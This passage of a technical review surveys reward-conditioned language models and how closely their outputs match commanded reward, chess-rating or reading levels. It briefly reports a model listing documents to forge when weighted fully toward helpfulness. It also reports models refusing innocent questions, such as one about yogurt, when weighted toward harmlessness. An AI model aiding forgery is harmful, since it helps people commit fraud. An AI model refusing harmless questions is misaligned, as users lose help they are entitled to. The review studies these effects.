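Under the p = ∞ rule, every command sets at least one reward to its maximum, because the largest weight is always at least 1/N. A reward gets a middle value only when the user cares less about it. The command of −0.8 for helpfulness in the table is low only to leave room for harmlessness, and the user would still prefer more help. This matches the optimisation problem, where the weighted total rises with every zᵢ that has a positive weight.

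The numbers are therefore meant to select a point on the frontier, not a point below it. A user could write two middle values, and the offline stage trains on many such labels, but the main experiments never use them as targets. The linear rule does when it turns equal weights into 0.0 and 0.0. Yang and colleagues count the resulting lower rewards as a defect, though they would be correct for someone who wanted an average response.

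### How well Rewards-in-Context traded one reward for another

Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 7B with two tasks. The first was answering users' questions, with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The second was summarising Reddit posts, with two reward models for human preference and one for faithfulness to the post. They varied the weights in steps of 0.1 and averaged each reward over 2,000 test prompts.

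Rewards-in-Context compares its results with two methods that use PPO. The first trains a separate model for each of five sets of weights, to maximize the weighted sum of the rewards. The second, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward and then averages the models' parameters in the proportions the user wants. Rewards-in-Context had the best trade-off frontier on all four pairs of rewards.

| Method | GPU-hours for two rewards |
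|---|---|
| PPO, five sets of weights | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, offline stage only | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context, one online round | 103.6 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two online rounds | 153.2 |

With two online rounds, the method took about a tenth of the time needed to train all five PPO models. Each PPO run took about 295 hours, so a developer who needed only one set of weights would save about half the training time. The rest of the saving comes from not having to train a new model whenever the weights change.

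Some of Rewards-in-Context's lead on the summaries may come from its starting point. Llama-2 wrote faithful summaries before fine-tuning, and its summaries became less faithful after ordinary fine-tuning on the task. The PPO methods started from the fine-tuned version, while Rewards-in-Context started from the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that their method did well because it kept the original model's strengths.

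In one printed example of this trade-off, a user says they want a job as a bank teller under a false identity. The model listed the documents to forge when all the weight was on helpfulness, gave ordinary advice about applying for jobs when the weights were equal, and asked what a "fake identity" was when all the weight was on harmlessness.

The method failed when the rewards tended to rise together. Yang and colleagues tried two general reward models with a correlation of 0.60, and then the length and reading level of summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. Changing the weights didn't produce a clear frontier in either case. They suggest that the model learned the correlation, so its output depended on only one of the two numbers. This is a problem for anyone who wants to set attributes separately, for example to get a long summary in simple language.

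### Successors that use weights instead of rewards

Several later methods also train one model for many preferences, but most put the weights themselves in the prompt. This removes the conversion step, along with the need to know each reward's range. It also changes what a user can ask for. A weight says how much a reward should count against the others, and a reward value says how much of it the response should have. A user who writes "50% humour" into a weight-conditioned model has not asked for half the maximum humour. (Not every successor made this change. Controllable Preference Optimization, another method from 2024, puts a desired level of each objective in the prompt.)

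Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train on pairs of the model's own responses, preferring the one with the higher weighted reward. They report better trade-offs between rewards than existing methods on two benchmarks. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, could not reproduce the spread of results on Llama-2 7B, where changing the reward weights hardly changed the rewards. The original experiments used a larger model and updated all its parameters. Lee and colleagues suspect that the method depends on how easy the model is to steer to begin with.

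The MAESTRO method starts the prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and uses PPO to raise the correspondingly weighted sum of the rewards. Its new feature is how it chooses which weights to train on. Training on weights near 50:50 worked well for balancing harmlessness with helpfulness but badly for balancing humour with helpfulness, which needed more extreme weights. MAESTRO therefore keeps a probability distribution over weights and, during training, shifts it towards those for which the model currently does worst.

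The model seems to learn something general about following reward weights. After training only on harmlessness and helpfulness, it could also trade humour against helpfulness when the prompt named them. Its rewards spanned a range four to five times as wide as those of a model given the same prompts without this training.

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) takes the choice away from the user and, according to Lee and colleagues, predicts suitable weights from each prompt.

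Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *UC-MOA*, argue against using numbers at all because language models are, in their view, poor at judging fine differences between them. They train a set of small networks that each combine the rewards into a single score in a different way, without ever lowering the score when a reward rises. They label each response with a token for the network that ranks it highest relative to other responses. The language model then learns what kind of text follows each token, much as in Quark, but the tokens stand for different trade-offs between rewards rather than reward levels.

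In a blind test, volunteers preferred this model's answers to those of Rewards-in-Context in 46 of 60 votes. This is weaker evidence than the vote count suggests, because 12 people each judged the same five pairs of answers. The test also does not isolate the effect of the numbers, since the two methods differ in how they group the training responses as well as how they label them. Even if these tokens are clearer than numbers, they do not let a user specify a reward level.

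He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, come closest to training a model to hit a target. Their method, MOC, writes the weights p in the prompt and uses PPO to increase

c₁ · Σ pᵢJᵢ − c₂ · max(0, gap − φ)

Here Jᵢ is the PPO objective for reward i, and the gap is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights. The penalty applies only when the gap exceeds the tolerance φ. At each step, the method chooses c₁ and c₂ so that the update improves both terms, if such an update exists.

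The second term makes each weight a target level as well. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and the model's average helpfulness reward is 0.5. If the gap is too large, the penalty pushes helpfulness down, although the first term still pushes it up. Neither Rewards-in-Context nor MAESTRO would ever lower helpfulness as a goal in itself. Comparing rewards with weights makes sense only if they are on the same scale.

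He and colleagues state that a higher reward is not always a better outcome when the aim is control. Yet their main measure of control is Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, not calibration error. It equals 1 when the rankings agree completely. They rank the results by the balance between the two rewards and check whether this ranking matches the order of the weights. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs of rewards, while Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 for humour against helpfulness and 0.91 for harmlessness against helpfulness. Separate PPO models, trained without a target, also scored 1.00.

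### Disagreement about how good the method is

Lee's and He's groups both reran Rewards-in-Context on Llama models and measured the quality of a frontier by its hypervolume. With two rewards, this is the area covered by all reward pairs that are above a fixed reference point and that at least one result matches or beats on both rewards. The groups chose their own reference points and used different prompts, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

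| Experiment | Rewards-in-Context | Rewarded Soups | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, humour and helpfulness | 6.69 | 6.10 | 14.18 |
| He and colleagues, harmlessness and helpfulness | 9.26 | 8.91 | 10.22 |
| Lee and colleagues, humour and helpfulness | 4.55 | 5.54 | 8.87 |
| Lee and colleagues, harmlessness and helpfulness | 6.60 | 8.79 | 10.59 |

Like Yang and colleagues, He and colleagues found Rewards-in-Context slightly ahead of Rewarded Soups, but Lee and colleagues found it behind. Each group also found its own new method best, so the order of the older methods probably depends on the dataset and how carefully they were tuned. The compute advantage of Rewards-in-Context has also narrowed. On Lee's hardware, training took 20.1 GPU-hours for Rewards-in-Context, 18.5 for Rewarded Soups and 9.0 for MAESTRO.

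A more serious problem appeared when Lee and colleagues rescored the same responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the Rewards-in-Context frontier fell well inside those of the PPO methods on both datasets tested. They explain that a model trained on a scorer's values learns to reproduce that particular scorer's behaviour. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the PPO models were also trained against the original scorers and still did better under the new ones.

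The new scorers also revealed that, on one of the datasets, models from every method refused innocent questions when most of the weight was on harmlessness. One of these questions was about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness scorer gave the refusals high rewards, but the new one scored them lower.

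## How closely do outputs match the commanded level?

Most studies of reward-conditioned models command only the highest reward level, but a few also test other levels. The most precise of these tests uses chess, where game results replace a scorer.

### Chess at a commanded strength

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated d points above an opponent should on average win this share of the points, counting a draw as half a win:

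1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 50 per cent, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 per cent. Beginners are rated about 500, and the best professionals about 3000.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie to play chess like a person of any given rating in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Allie has 355 million parameters and treats a game as text, with each move as a token. It learned from 91 million fast games played by people on the website Lichess, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point rating band.

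Each game in the training data begins with two labels, one for each player's rating. A separate token for every rating would have left few examples per token, and the model would have had to discover for itself that 1500 is close to 1505. Allie instead learns only two vectors, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000. The label for a rating k is a blend of the two:

label(k) = γ · weak + (1 − γ) · strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

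A rating of 1500, for example, gives a blend of 60 per cent weak and 40 per cent strong. The labels therefore include the order of the levels and the distances between them, whereas a model trained with Quark has to learn the order of its tokens from examples.

Zhang and colleagues then put several versions of Allie and an older system called Maia on Lichess, where people played 7,483 games against them. Allie's label matched the opponent's rating, so a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 50 per cent against everyone. The researchers sorted the opponents into 200-point rating bands and calculated the rating that the model's results implied in each band. The calibration error is the gap between this rating and the opponents' average rating.

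| System | Average error | Largest error | Achieved against players rated about 1100 | Achieved against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, label only | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, label and fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, label and adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

With the label alone, Allie missed the commanded rating by 127 points on average. A player rated 127 points below an opponent scores about a third of the available game points, compared with half for an equal player. Most of the error came from the top of the scale. Allie played roughly evenly with players rated below 2100 but scored only 11.1 per cent against those above 2400. Raising the command by 1,400 points, from about 1100 to about 2500, raised the achieved rating by about 1,000.

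Maia is a set of nine models, each trained on players in a different rating range. The strongest, trained on players rated about 1900, did as well against opponents rated 2500 as Allie did when commanded to play at 2500.

Adding search brought the achieved ratings closer to the commands on average. Before each move, Allie explored an average of 50 possible continuations, using its own predictions of moves and winners. An adaptive version, which explored more continuations where it predicted that a person would think for longer, reduced the average error to 49 points. With a gap of that size, the weaker player would be expected to score 43 per cent. Search seems to have helped by adding strength that the label alone could not produce. But Allie was already slightly too strong for beginners, and search raised its achieved rating from 1134 to 1196 when the command was about 1100.

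Chance may account for some of the remaining 49 points. If the games were evenly divided among the five systems tested and eight rating bands, each combination had fewer than 200 games, and luck would typically shift a measured rating by around 25 points.

The study did not measure how much Allie's playing strength varied from game to game. A single game produces only a win, a draw or a loss, which gives little indication of how strongly the model played in it. By the researchers' main measure, search did not make the play less human. Allie's preferred move matched the human player's 55.7 per cent of the time without search and 55.9 per cent with it. However, some opponents complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses when only one move made sense.

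Even in chess, the achieved level depends on how it is measured. In another version, Zhang and colleagues fixed Allie's label at 2500 and always played its most probable move. Its results against players rated 2500 implied a rating of 2260, but its results against players rated 1100 implied a rating of only 1799. The score is a poor measure of how much stronger one side is when that side wins nearly every game.

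*CHSM8* (2026), which describes a chess model that takes written instructions about style, also shows that a rating can depend on the opponents. One version earned a rating of 1890 against Stockfish, a chess program set to play at 2000, while a rival earned 2001. Based on these ratings, it should have scored about 35 per cent against the rival, but it scored 57.5 per cent. Its rating was 2006 when calculated from all the games among the models. Allie's test doesn't rely on a single computer opponent, but the ratings Allie achieved might not hold against other programs.

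Newer chess models use both blended and categorical rating labels. *Chessformer* (2026) uses Allie's blending for Maia-3, with end points at 0 and 5000. Maia-2, which *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses to study how a model simulates weaker players, has 11 rating categories. The highest covers all ratings from 2000 up, so a user cannot ask for 2500 specifically.

### Stories at a commanded language level

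For text, the closest equivalent is a test of language difficulty. In *From Tarzan to Tolkien*, Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024) trained models to write stories for language learners at the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference, a standard scale in language teaching that runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. They numbered the levels from 1 to 6.

Their scorer estimates a text's level from its word rarity, sentence structure and mix of parts of speech. It explained about 80 per cent of the variation in the assigned levels of texts held out from training.

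GPT-4 wrote the 2,000 training stories, covering each of 1,000 plots at two random levels. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on these stories, with the level as a control token after the plot. They then trained the models further using PPO, with a reward that fell as the squared distance from the commanded level grew. They tested each model on 50 plots with random commanded levels.

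The error is the average squared difference between the commanded level and the scorer's rating. Its square root gives a typical miss in levels. For comparison, the first row of the table gives the calculated error for a model that always wrote at level 3.5, whatever the command.

| Model | Average squared error | Typical miss in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3.5 | 2.92 | 1.71 |
| Llama 2, labels only | 0.81 | 0.90 |
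| Mistral, labels only | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Mistral, labels and PPO | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2, labels and PPO | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2, labels and PPO, best of three | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The model trained on labels alone had about a quarter of the error of a model that ignores the command. A typical story still missed by almost a whole level, so someone who asked for B1 could easily get A2 or B2. Part of the error came from the labels, which recorded the level requested from GPT-4. GPT-4's own squared error with the same prompt was 0.39, so a model that imitated its stories perfectly would have had that error too.

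The squared error combines calibration error with spread. A model that always wrote 0.9 levels too high would score 0.81, and so would one that was right on average but varied with a standard deviation of 0.9. Malik and colleagues do not separate the two. They report that the fine-tuned models clearly responded to the commands but that their output was out of line with the scorer, which suggests that calibration error was at least part of the problem.

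For the last row of the table, the model wrote three stories for each command, and a program kept the one that the scorer rated closest to the target. This reduced the squared error from 0.39 to 0.15, about two fifths of its original value. If all the error had been random, bell-shaped variation around the target, it would have fallen to about a fifth. Some of the error therefore seems to have been common to all three stories, as would happen if some commands or plots consistently led the model to the wrong level.

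The main results average over all six levels, so they don't show whether the middle levels were harder to hit than A1 or C2. PPO reduced quality only slightly. GPT-4 rated the labels-only Llama 2 stories 9.3 out of 10 for fluency and 9.8 for consistency with the plot, compared with 9.2 and 9.6 after PPO. These ratings also average over all levels. Running PPO for too long could reduce quality further, as the model began to produce repetition or nonsense.

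Thirteen volunteers checked the scorer by reading pairs of stories written for random levels and picking the harder one. They agreed with the scorer more often when its ratings of the two stories were further apart. From this, Malik and colleagues estimate that people cannot perceive errors smaller than about half a level (a squared error of 0.25). Only the best-of-three version's error is below this limit.

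Easily visible properties are also easier to control in video game levels. *Level Generation Through Large Language Models* (2023) describes models that write levels for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Stating the desired share of empty tiles in the prompt worked, but stating the desired solution length did not.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 1 to 5

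Quality ratings are closer to the rewards that developers use to train assistants. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) published the fullest comparison for these ratings in *Controllable Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on responses labelled with control tokens. The tokens ranged from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and honesty, based on GPT-4's ratings, and had two values for harmlessness.

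The full method adds a second stage, which trains on pairs of responses and favours the response in each pair whose ratings are closer to the command. If the command for helpfulness is 3, a response rated 3 beats one rated 5, other things being equal. For attributes without a command, a higher rating still counts in a response's favour.

Guo and colleagues commanded each level in turn and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 10. The table compares three versions of the model. For helpfulness, the middle version was trained on labels and then with ordinary direct preference optimisation, which does not use the commanded level.

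| Command | Helpfulness, labels only | Helpfulness, ordinary second stage | Helpfulness, full method | Honesty, labels only | Honesty, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 | 8.02 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 8.02 | 6.86 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 7.96 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.26 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.54 | 8.80 |

After training on labels alone, helpfulness rises with each commanded level, but only by 2.15 points from the lowest to the highest. Each step has less effect than the one before it. Half of the rise comes between levels 1 and 2, and very little comes between levels 4 and 5. An ordinary second training stage almost removes the effect of the command.

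The full method covers a much wider range, from 1.29 to 6.92, but the increase is very uneven, with more than half of it between commands 2 and 3. No command gives an average of 4, because command 2 gives about 2 and command 3 gives more than 5. Commands 4 and 5 give nearly the same result.

Calibration error is hard to state because the commands run from 1 to 5 and the test scores from 1 to 10. If the commands are doubled as a rough conversion, the average error is about 1.8 points with labels only and 1.5 with the full method. The labels-only model comes within 0.11 points of the target at command 3, but this is mostly because its average scores stay between 4.5 and 6.6 whatever the command, and the target of 6 lies within that range.

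Honesty follows the command less closely. With labels only, the scores for commands 1 to 3 are almost the same. With the full method, answers score 0.54 lower for honesty under command 3 than under command 2, and this reversal appears in four of the five subject areas tested: education, biomedicine, finance and science. The drop is probably more than scoring noise, because Guo and colleagues report averages of 8.80 and 8.66 for the top honesty command in two separate comparisons, a difference of only 0.14.

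The harmlessness test used prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The full method scored 1.56 at the low setting and 7.64 at the high one. With labels only, the scores were 5.10 and 6.30. Testing two settings is enough to show that a command has an effect, but not how closely outputs match commands in the middle of the scale.

The side effects are large. The next table shows all three attributes when the researchers set one to its maximum and gave no command for the other two.

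| Attribute set to the maximum | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
| Honesty | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
| Harmlessness | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |

Commanding the highest harmlessness lowered the model's helpfulness to 4.09, below its score when the commanded helpfulness was 3. The paper's headline average of 7.69 combines the best score in each column, so reaching it requires a different command for each test. No single command in the table averages more than 6.71.

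Commanding a higher helpfulness may also raise scores partly by making responses longer, since GPT-4 tends to favor longer ones. In one printed example, a user asks for the opening paragraph of a story about time travel. The response has about 60 words at a helpfulness of 3, 155 at 4 and 230 at 5. Guo and colleagues report only averages at each level, so the spread is unknown. A command of 3 might produce mostly mediocre answers, or a mixture of good and bad ones.

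### Rewards from reward models and toxicity classifiers

There is less evidence for models that learned from a reward model's numerical scores. Hu and colleagues printed one example, a question about how to improve time management, answered at three commanded reward levels. At 5.0, the model gave a long list of sensible advice. At 0.0, it asked what kinds of things the user needed to do. At −5.0, it wrote a garbled request for Python code involving differential equations.

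The three responses get worse as the commanded reward falls, and Hu and colleagues observed similar cases in their tests. But they do not report the responses' rewards, though their reward model could have scored them. A reward of 0 was supposed to mean an average training response, and a single short question is not obviously average.

Two of the three commands were also far outside the range of most training rewards. Hu and colleagues chose 5.0 for their main tests because it worked better. That setting is useful for getting good answers but not for measuring how closely the model follows a command.

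Yang and colleagues tested a range of commands when they developed Rewards-in-Context. They trained a model on one reward at a time, plotted the rewards it achieved on test prompts against those commanded, and found a positive correlation. They also saw potential for reaching rewards above those in the training data. They report no calibration error or spread.

Their rules for converting preferences into commands are based on the assumption that this relationship is roughly linear. Their two best rules gave very similar results, which suggests that the relationship flattens near the top of the scale, at least when the rewards conflict.

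Lu and colleagues generated text from Quark with each of its five reward tokens at several points during training. At every point, toxicity fell steadily from the worst token to the best, but the level each token produced kept changing as training went on.

This makes calibration error awkward to define for Quark. One could compare the reward of each token's output with the average reward of the quantile the token represented at the time, but Lu and colleagues report only how toxic the output was. They trusted the ordering enough to suggest that developers could delete the high-toxicity tokens before releasing a model, so that users could not request that level. The remaining tokens would still sometimes produce toxic text.

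Similarly, scores in SteerLM's toxicity demonstration rose in order across the four settings, but they can't be used to calculate a calibration error.

### Which attributes follow the command

The table compares the results on the four measures. In the last two columns, "no" means the study did not report the measure across the commanded levels.

| Attribute | Levels tested | Ordering | Calibration error | Spread | Side effects |
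|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess strength, label only | Ratings from about 1100 to 2500 | Good | 127 points on average | No | Human likeness of moves |
| Language level, label only | 6 | Good | 0.8 to 0.9 levels, including spread | Only combined with calibration error | Average quality over all levels |
| Helpfulness, full method | 5 | Good, but 4 and 5 nearly equal | About 1.5 out of 10, by a rough conversion | No | Large, at the top command |
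| Honesty, full method | 5 | Reversed between 2 and 3 | Not stated | No | Large, at the top command |
| Toxicity, Quark | 5 | Good | Not stated | No | No |
| Toxicity, SteerLM | 4 | Good | Not stated | No | No |
| Single reward, Rewards-in-Context | A range of values | Positive correlation | Not stated | No | No |
| Single reward, Hu and colleagues | 3, for one printed question | Plausible | Not stated | No | No |

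Outputs match the commanded level most closely for chess strength and language level. With the label alone, the chess model Allie's average error is about 9 per cent of the distance between its weakest and strongest opponents. For language level, the typical error with labels alone is 17 to 18 per cent of the distance from A1 to C2. The two figures are not directly comparable because the one for language level includes the spread of outputs and Allie's does not.

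A possible explanation is that both attributes are visible throughout the output. Hard words and long sentences can appear anywhere in a story, and a strong player's choices differ from a weak player's in many positions. The length of a Sokoban solution, by contrast, depends on how the whole level fits together, and moving one box can change it completely. Honesty may be difficult because an answer can be partly true in many ways, so a rating of 3 does not describe any particular kind of text. Five or six attributes are too few to test these ideas, and the studies differ in their models, amounts of data and labels.

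For learned preference rewards, which matter most for assistants, there is very little evidence, mainly a reported correlation for Rewards-in-Context and one question from Hu's experiment. The helpfulness results are more detailed, but the labels and test scores both came from GPT-4's ratings, on different scales, and the most responsive model had a second training stage that rewarded it for hitting the target. None of these results shows how far a model's responses are from a commanded intermediate reward on its training scale, or how much they vary around that level. Someone who commands a reward of 0.5 can reasonably expect better responses on average than at −2, but would have to score a batch of them to find out whether they average 0.5.

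## Why do outputs miss the commanded level?

If a scorer always gives the same response the same reward, a model that has learned the conditional distribution perfectly will produce only responses in the commanded band, the range of rewards that share a label. As long as some response to the prompt falls in that band, any miss on that scorer comes from imperfect learning or the sampling method.

### How much a small training error can cost

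Call the true conditional distribution for some prompt and command P, the model's distribution Q, and the set of responses in the band B. Every response that P can produce is in B, so the model's chance of landing in the band is at least its total probability for those responses:

Q(B) ≥ Σ Q(y) = Σ P(y) · Q(y)/P(y)

The right-hand side is the average of Q/P over responses drawn from P. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

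log Q(B) ≥ Σ P(y) · log(Q(y)/P(y)) = −KL(P ‖ Q)

If the KL divergence over a whole response is ε, then

Q(B) ≥ e^(−ε)

Next-token training reduces this same divergence. Even a perfect model has some minimum loss on each token, and ε is the total excess above that minimum over the whole response. It is measured in nats, the unit of information when logarithms are natural. With 200 tokens and an excess of 0.005 nats each, ε is 1 and the guarantee is only 37 per cent.

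| Excess loss per token | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 nats | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.005 nats | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |

These figures are lower bounds on the hit rate. A model with an ε of 1 would still hit the band every time if all its error were in word choices that don't affect the reward. The hit rate falls to the lower bound when the whole error consists of outputs landing outside the band.

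That worst case is easy to reach. Suppose there are ten equally common levels and a model ignores the label but is otherwise perfect. Its ε is log 10, or 2.3 nats, so the guaranteed hit rate is 10 per cent, which is exactly how often it hits the level by chance. Over 200 tokens, ignoring the label adds only 0.0115 nats per token to the loss. Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards following the label, and a developer watching the average loss could easily overlook a model that half ignores it.

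### Rare levels and unattainable levels

The average loss also hides differences between levels. If 2 per cent of the training responses have a certain label, ε could be 5 for that label and zero for all others, and the average would be only 0.1. The guarantee for the rare label would then be 0.7 per cent.

When rewards are written to one decimal place, very few responses have extreme labels. If the roughly 100,000 responses that Hu and colleagues labelled followed a bell curve, about 4,000 would have the label 0.0, about 175 would have 2.5, and only one would have 4.0. Yang and colleagues found that rewards in their data also clustered towards the middle. Quark avoids this shortage by using equal-sized groups, but the groups at the ends then cover a wide range of rewards.

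In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on how far a trained agent's average return can fall below that of a perfectly trained one. The limit is proportional to √L/α, where L is the average KL loss and α is the probability that the recorded behaviour earns the commanded return, so halving α doubles the possible shortfall. The part of the limit that depends on the amount of data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving that part takes 16 times as many episodes. A model may do much better than this limit if it can apply what it learned at common levels to rare ones.

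Some prompts have no answer at the commanded reward level. A yes-or-no question, for example, has hardly any answers of expert-level complexity, although other prompts in the training data have many. When no answer reaches the commanded level, p(y|x,r) is undefined, and the output depends on how the network generalises. Suppose a user commands an 8, but 30 per cent of the prompts allow at most a 5. Even a model that gets as close as possible on every prompt will average 7.1. Commanding a 9 might raise the average towards 8, but only by overshooting on the prompts that allowed an 8.

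A level can also be unattainable for an agent because the recorded episodes that reached it were lucky. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained agent meets its command on average if the environment has no randomness, the initial command is a return that occurs in the data, and the agent subtracts each reward from the command as it earns it. The same is true of a language model that writes a single response, if the scorer is deterministic.

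### Coarse bands and badly learned numbers

When each label covers a band of rewards, even a perfect model reproduces the mixture of rewards in that band. A user can't request 0.55 specifically if the label covers 0.4 to 0.6. If rewards are evenly spread on a scale from 0 to 1, five equal bands leave a standard deviation of about 0.06 within each band, and ten bands would halve that.

Finer reward labels help only if the model can tell them apart. According to the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's input layer treats each number token as a separate item, and nothing in the design encodes that 10 is less than 11. Round numbers and small integers dominate the training text, so long decimals appear too rarely for the model to learn them well.

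*MoMaTune* (2026) measured how well seven pretrained models distinguish important digits from unimportant ones. Changing a number's first decimal digit alters its value a thousand times as much as changing the fourth, but it moved the models' internal representation of a record containing the number only 1.12 to 2.14 times as far. The result was similar for models that read digits singly and those that read them in groups of three.

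However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) recovered the values of number tokens almost perfectly from the input layers of several open models by looking for wave-like patterns, though OLMo 2 32B was an exception. The two findings are compatible, because a network can hold a number's exact value and still make little use of it, and a decimal split into several tokens is harder to read than a single number token. Neither study trained models to follow rewards, and such training might teach them to read the digits better. Poorly learned numerals may be one reason Prabhumoye's two-decimal toxicity labels worked worse than two fixed values.

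### Attributes that rise and fall together

Long summaries tend to use harder language. Suppose the correlation between length and reading level is 0.35 and both follow a bell curve. A perfect model told to write a summary two standard deviations longer than average will also raise the reading level by 0.7 standard deviations. This side effect isn't a learning error, because the long summaries in the training data are harder to read.

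Commanding both attributes may not solve the problem, because the combination may be rare in the training data. If length and difficulty have a correlation of 0.35, summaries two standard deviations longer and simpler than average are about 24 times rarer than summaries two standard deviations longer and more difficult than average. At a correlation of 0.60, they are about 1,800 times rarer. The model then has few examples that separate the two attributes, so ignoring one of the commanded numbers adds little to its training loss. That fits the failure Yang and colleagues saw, where changing the balance between correlated rewards produced no clear trade-off.

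### Text that outweighs the label

The model predicts what comes next from the label, the prompt and the answer so far, and the label is much shorter than the other two. Castillo and colleagues show that the label can lower the best achievable loss only by the information it adds to the preceding text. Halfway through a mediocre answer, the text already shows that the answer is mediocre, so the label adds almost no information.

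The label and the partial answer always agree in training, but they may not during generation. If a model commanded to be polite writes an insult, it has to continue from a polite label and a rude partial answer, a combination that never occurred in its training data. The insult may then affect the continuation more than the label does. Castillo and colleagues use the term "context momentum" for cases where the most likely next token conflicts with the desired one. Their shuffled training documents are meant to counter it.

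*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar weakness in agents. A transformer combines its input tokens using attention weights that add up to one, so giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for others. In a Decision Transformer controlling a simulated four-legged robot, the first layer gave most of the weight to the tokens describing the robot's situation and very little to the commanded return. The robot earned far more than the commanded return at every level tested.

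One remedy sends the return through a separate path. One component attends only to the commanded returns, so other tokens can't compete for its attention. Another uses the current return to scale and shift the representation of each situation and action. Together, the two components reduced the average gap between commanded and obtained returns by 54.9 per cent on simulated robots and 34.4 per cent on Atari games. Attention weights in one layer are a rough guide to what influences a network, so the remedy's success is better evidence than the weights that other tokens draw attention away from the return.

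### Low-temperature sampling

Programs often sample text at a low temperature, a setting that makes probable tokens even more probable. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it nearly always picks the most probable token. The e^(−ε) guarantee holds only at a temperature of 1, so at other temperatures even a perfect model can miss the commanded level.

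*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that has perfectly learned to imitate a mixture of chess players. At a temperature of 1, its average reward is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low temperature, it plays the move the group favours, which amounts to a majority vote. Suppose each player finds the right move 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. The model then finds the right move 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and always finds it at a temperature near 0.

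Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess chess games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. For the model limited to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, where it presumably prevented blunders. The model limited to 1500 didn't surpass its players. Its training games had less varied moves, and the researchers suggest that low temperature, which acts like a vote among the players, helps less when the players make the same mistakes.

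These models had no rating labels, so the experiment doesn't directly test how a model responds to a commanded rating. The ratings also come from 300 games per model against one program, Stockfish. But the mechanism should apply to a labelled model too, so someone who commanded a rating of 1000 and sampled at a low temperature would probably face an opponent stronger than 1000. This gain in strength has limits, since the chess model Allie still fell short of 2500 when its label was fixed at 2500 and it always played its most probable move.

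Low temperature can also lower the achieved level. A mildly rude reply might contain one rude word in fifty, so at almost every position a polite word is more probable than a rude one. A model that always picks the most probable word will therefore write a polite reply. This could matter a good deal for intermediate levels, since text at many of them is ordinary apart from occasional lapses.

### Commands beyond the training range

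*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the choice of a target return as a compromise, because a low target may lead the agent to imitate mediocre behaviour and a high one takes it outside its data. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, worked out how the error grows. They studied diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. A scorer learns from a small labelled set and labels a much larger one, and the generator trains on those labels. Their theorem limits the gap between the target and the average true reward to the sum of three errors:

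- The scorer is wrong about the true reward, especially far from the examples it learned from.
- The generator gets the distribution wrong among realistic outputs.
- The generator produces unrealistic outputs, which may have much lower rewards.

The upper limit on the generator's error among realistic outputs grows in proportion to the target at first. In one special case, it grows with the square of the target once the target exceeds the number of underlying dimensions in the data. Halving this limit takes 64 times as many examples. A later analysis, *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024), does without the learned scorer, but the gap between commanded and actual reward still depends on how far the commanded outputs are from the training data.

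In a simulation with 16 underlying dimensions, the average reward rose almost linearly with the target while the target was small. As the target rose further, the average began to fall and the spread of rewards widened. The theory covers continuous data, so its results are only suggestive for language models.

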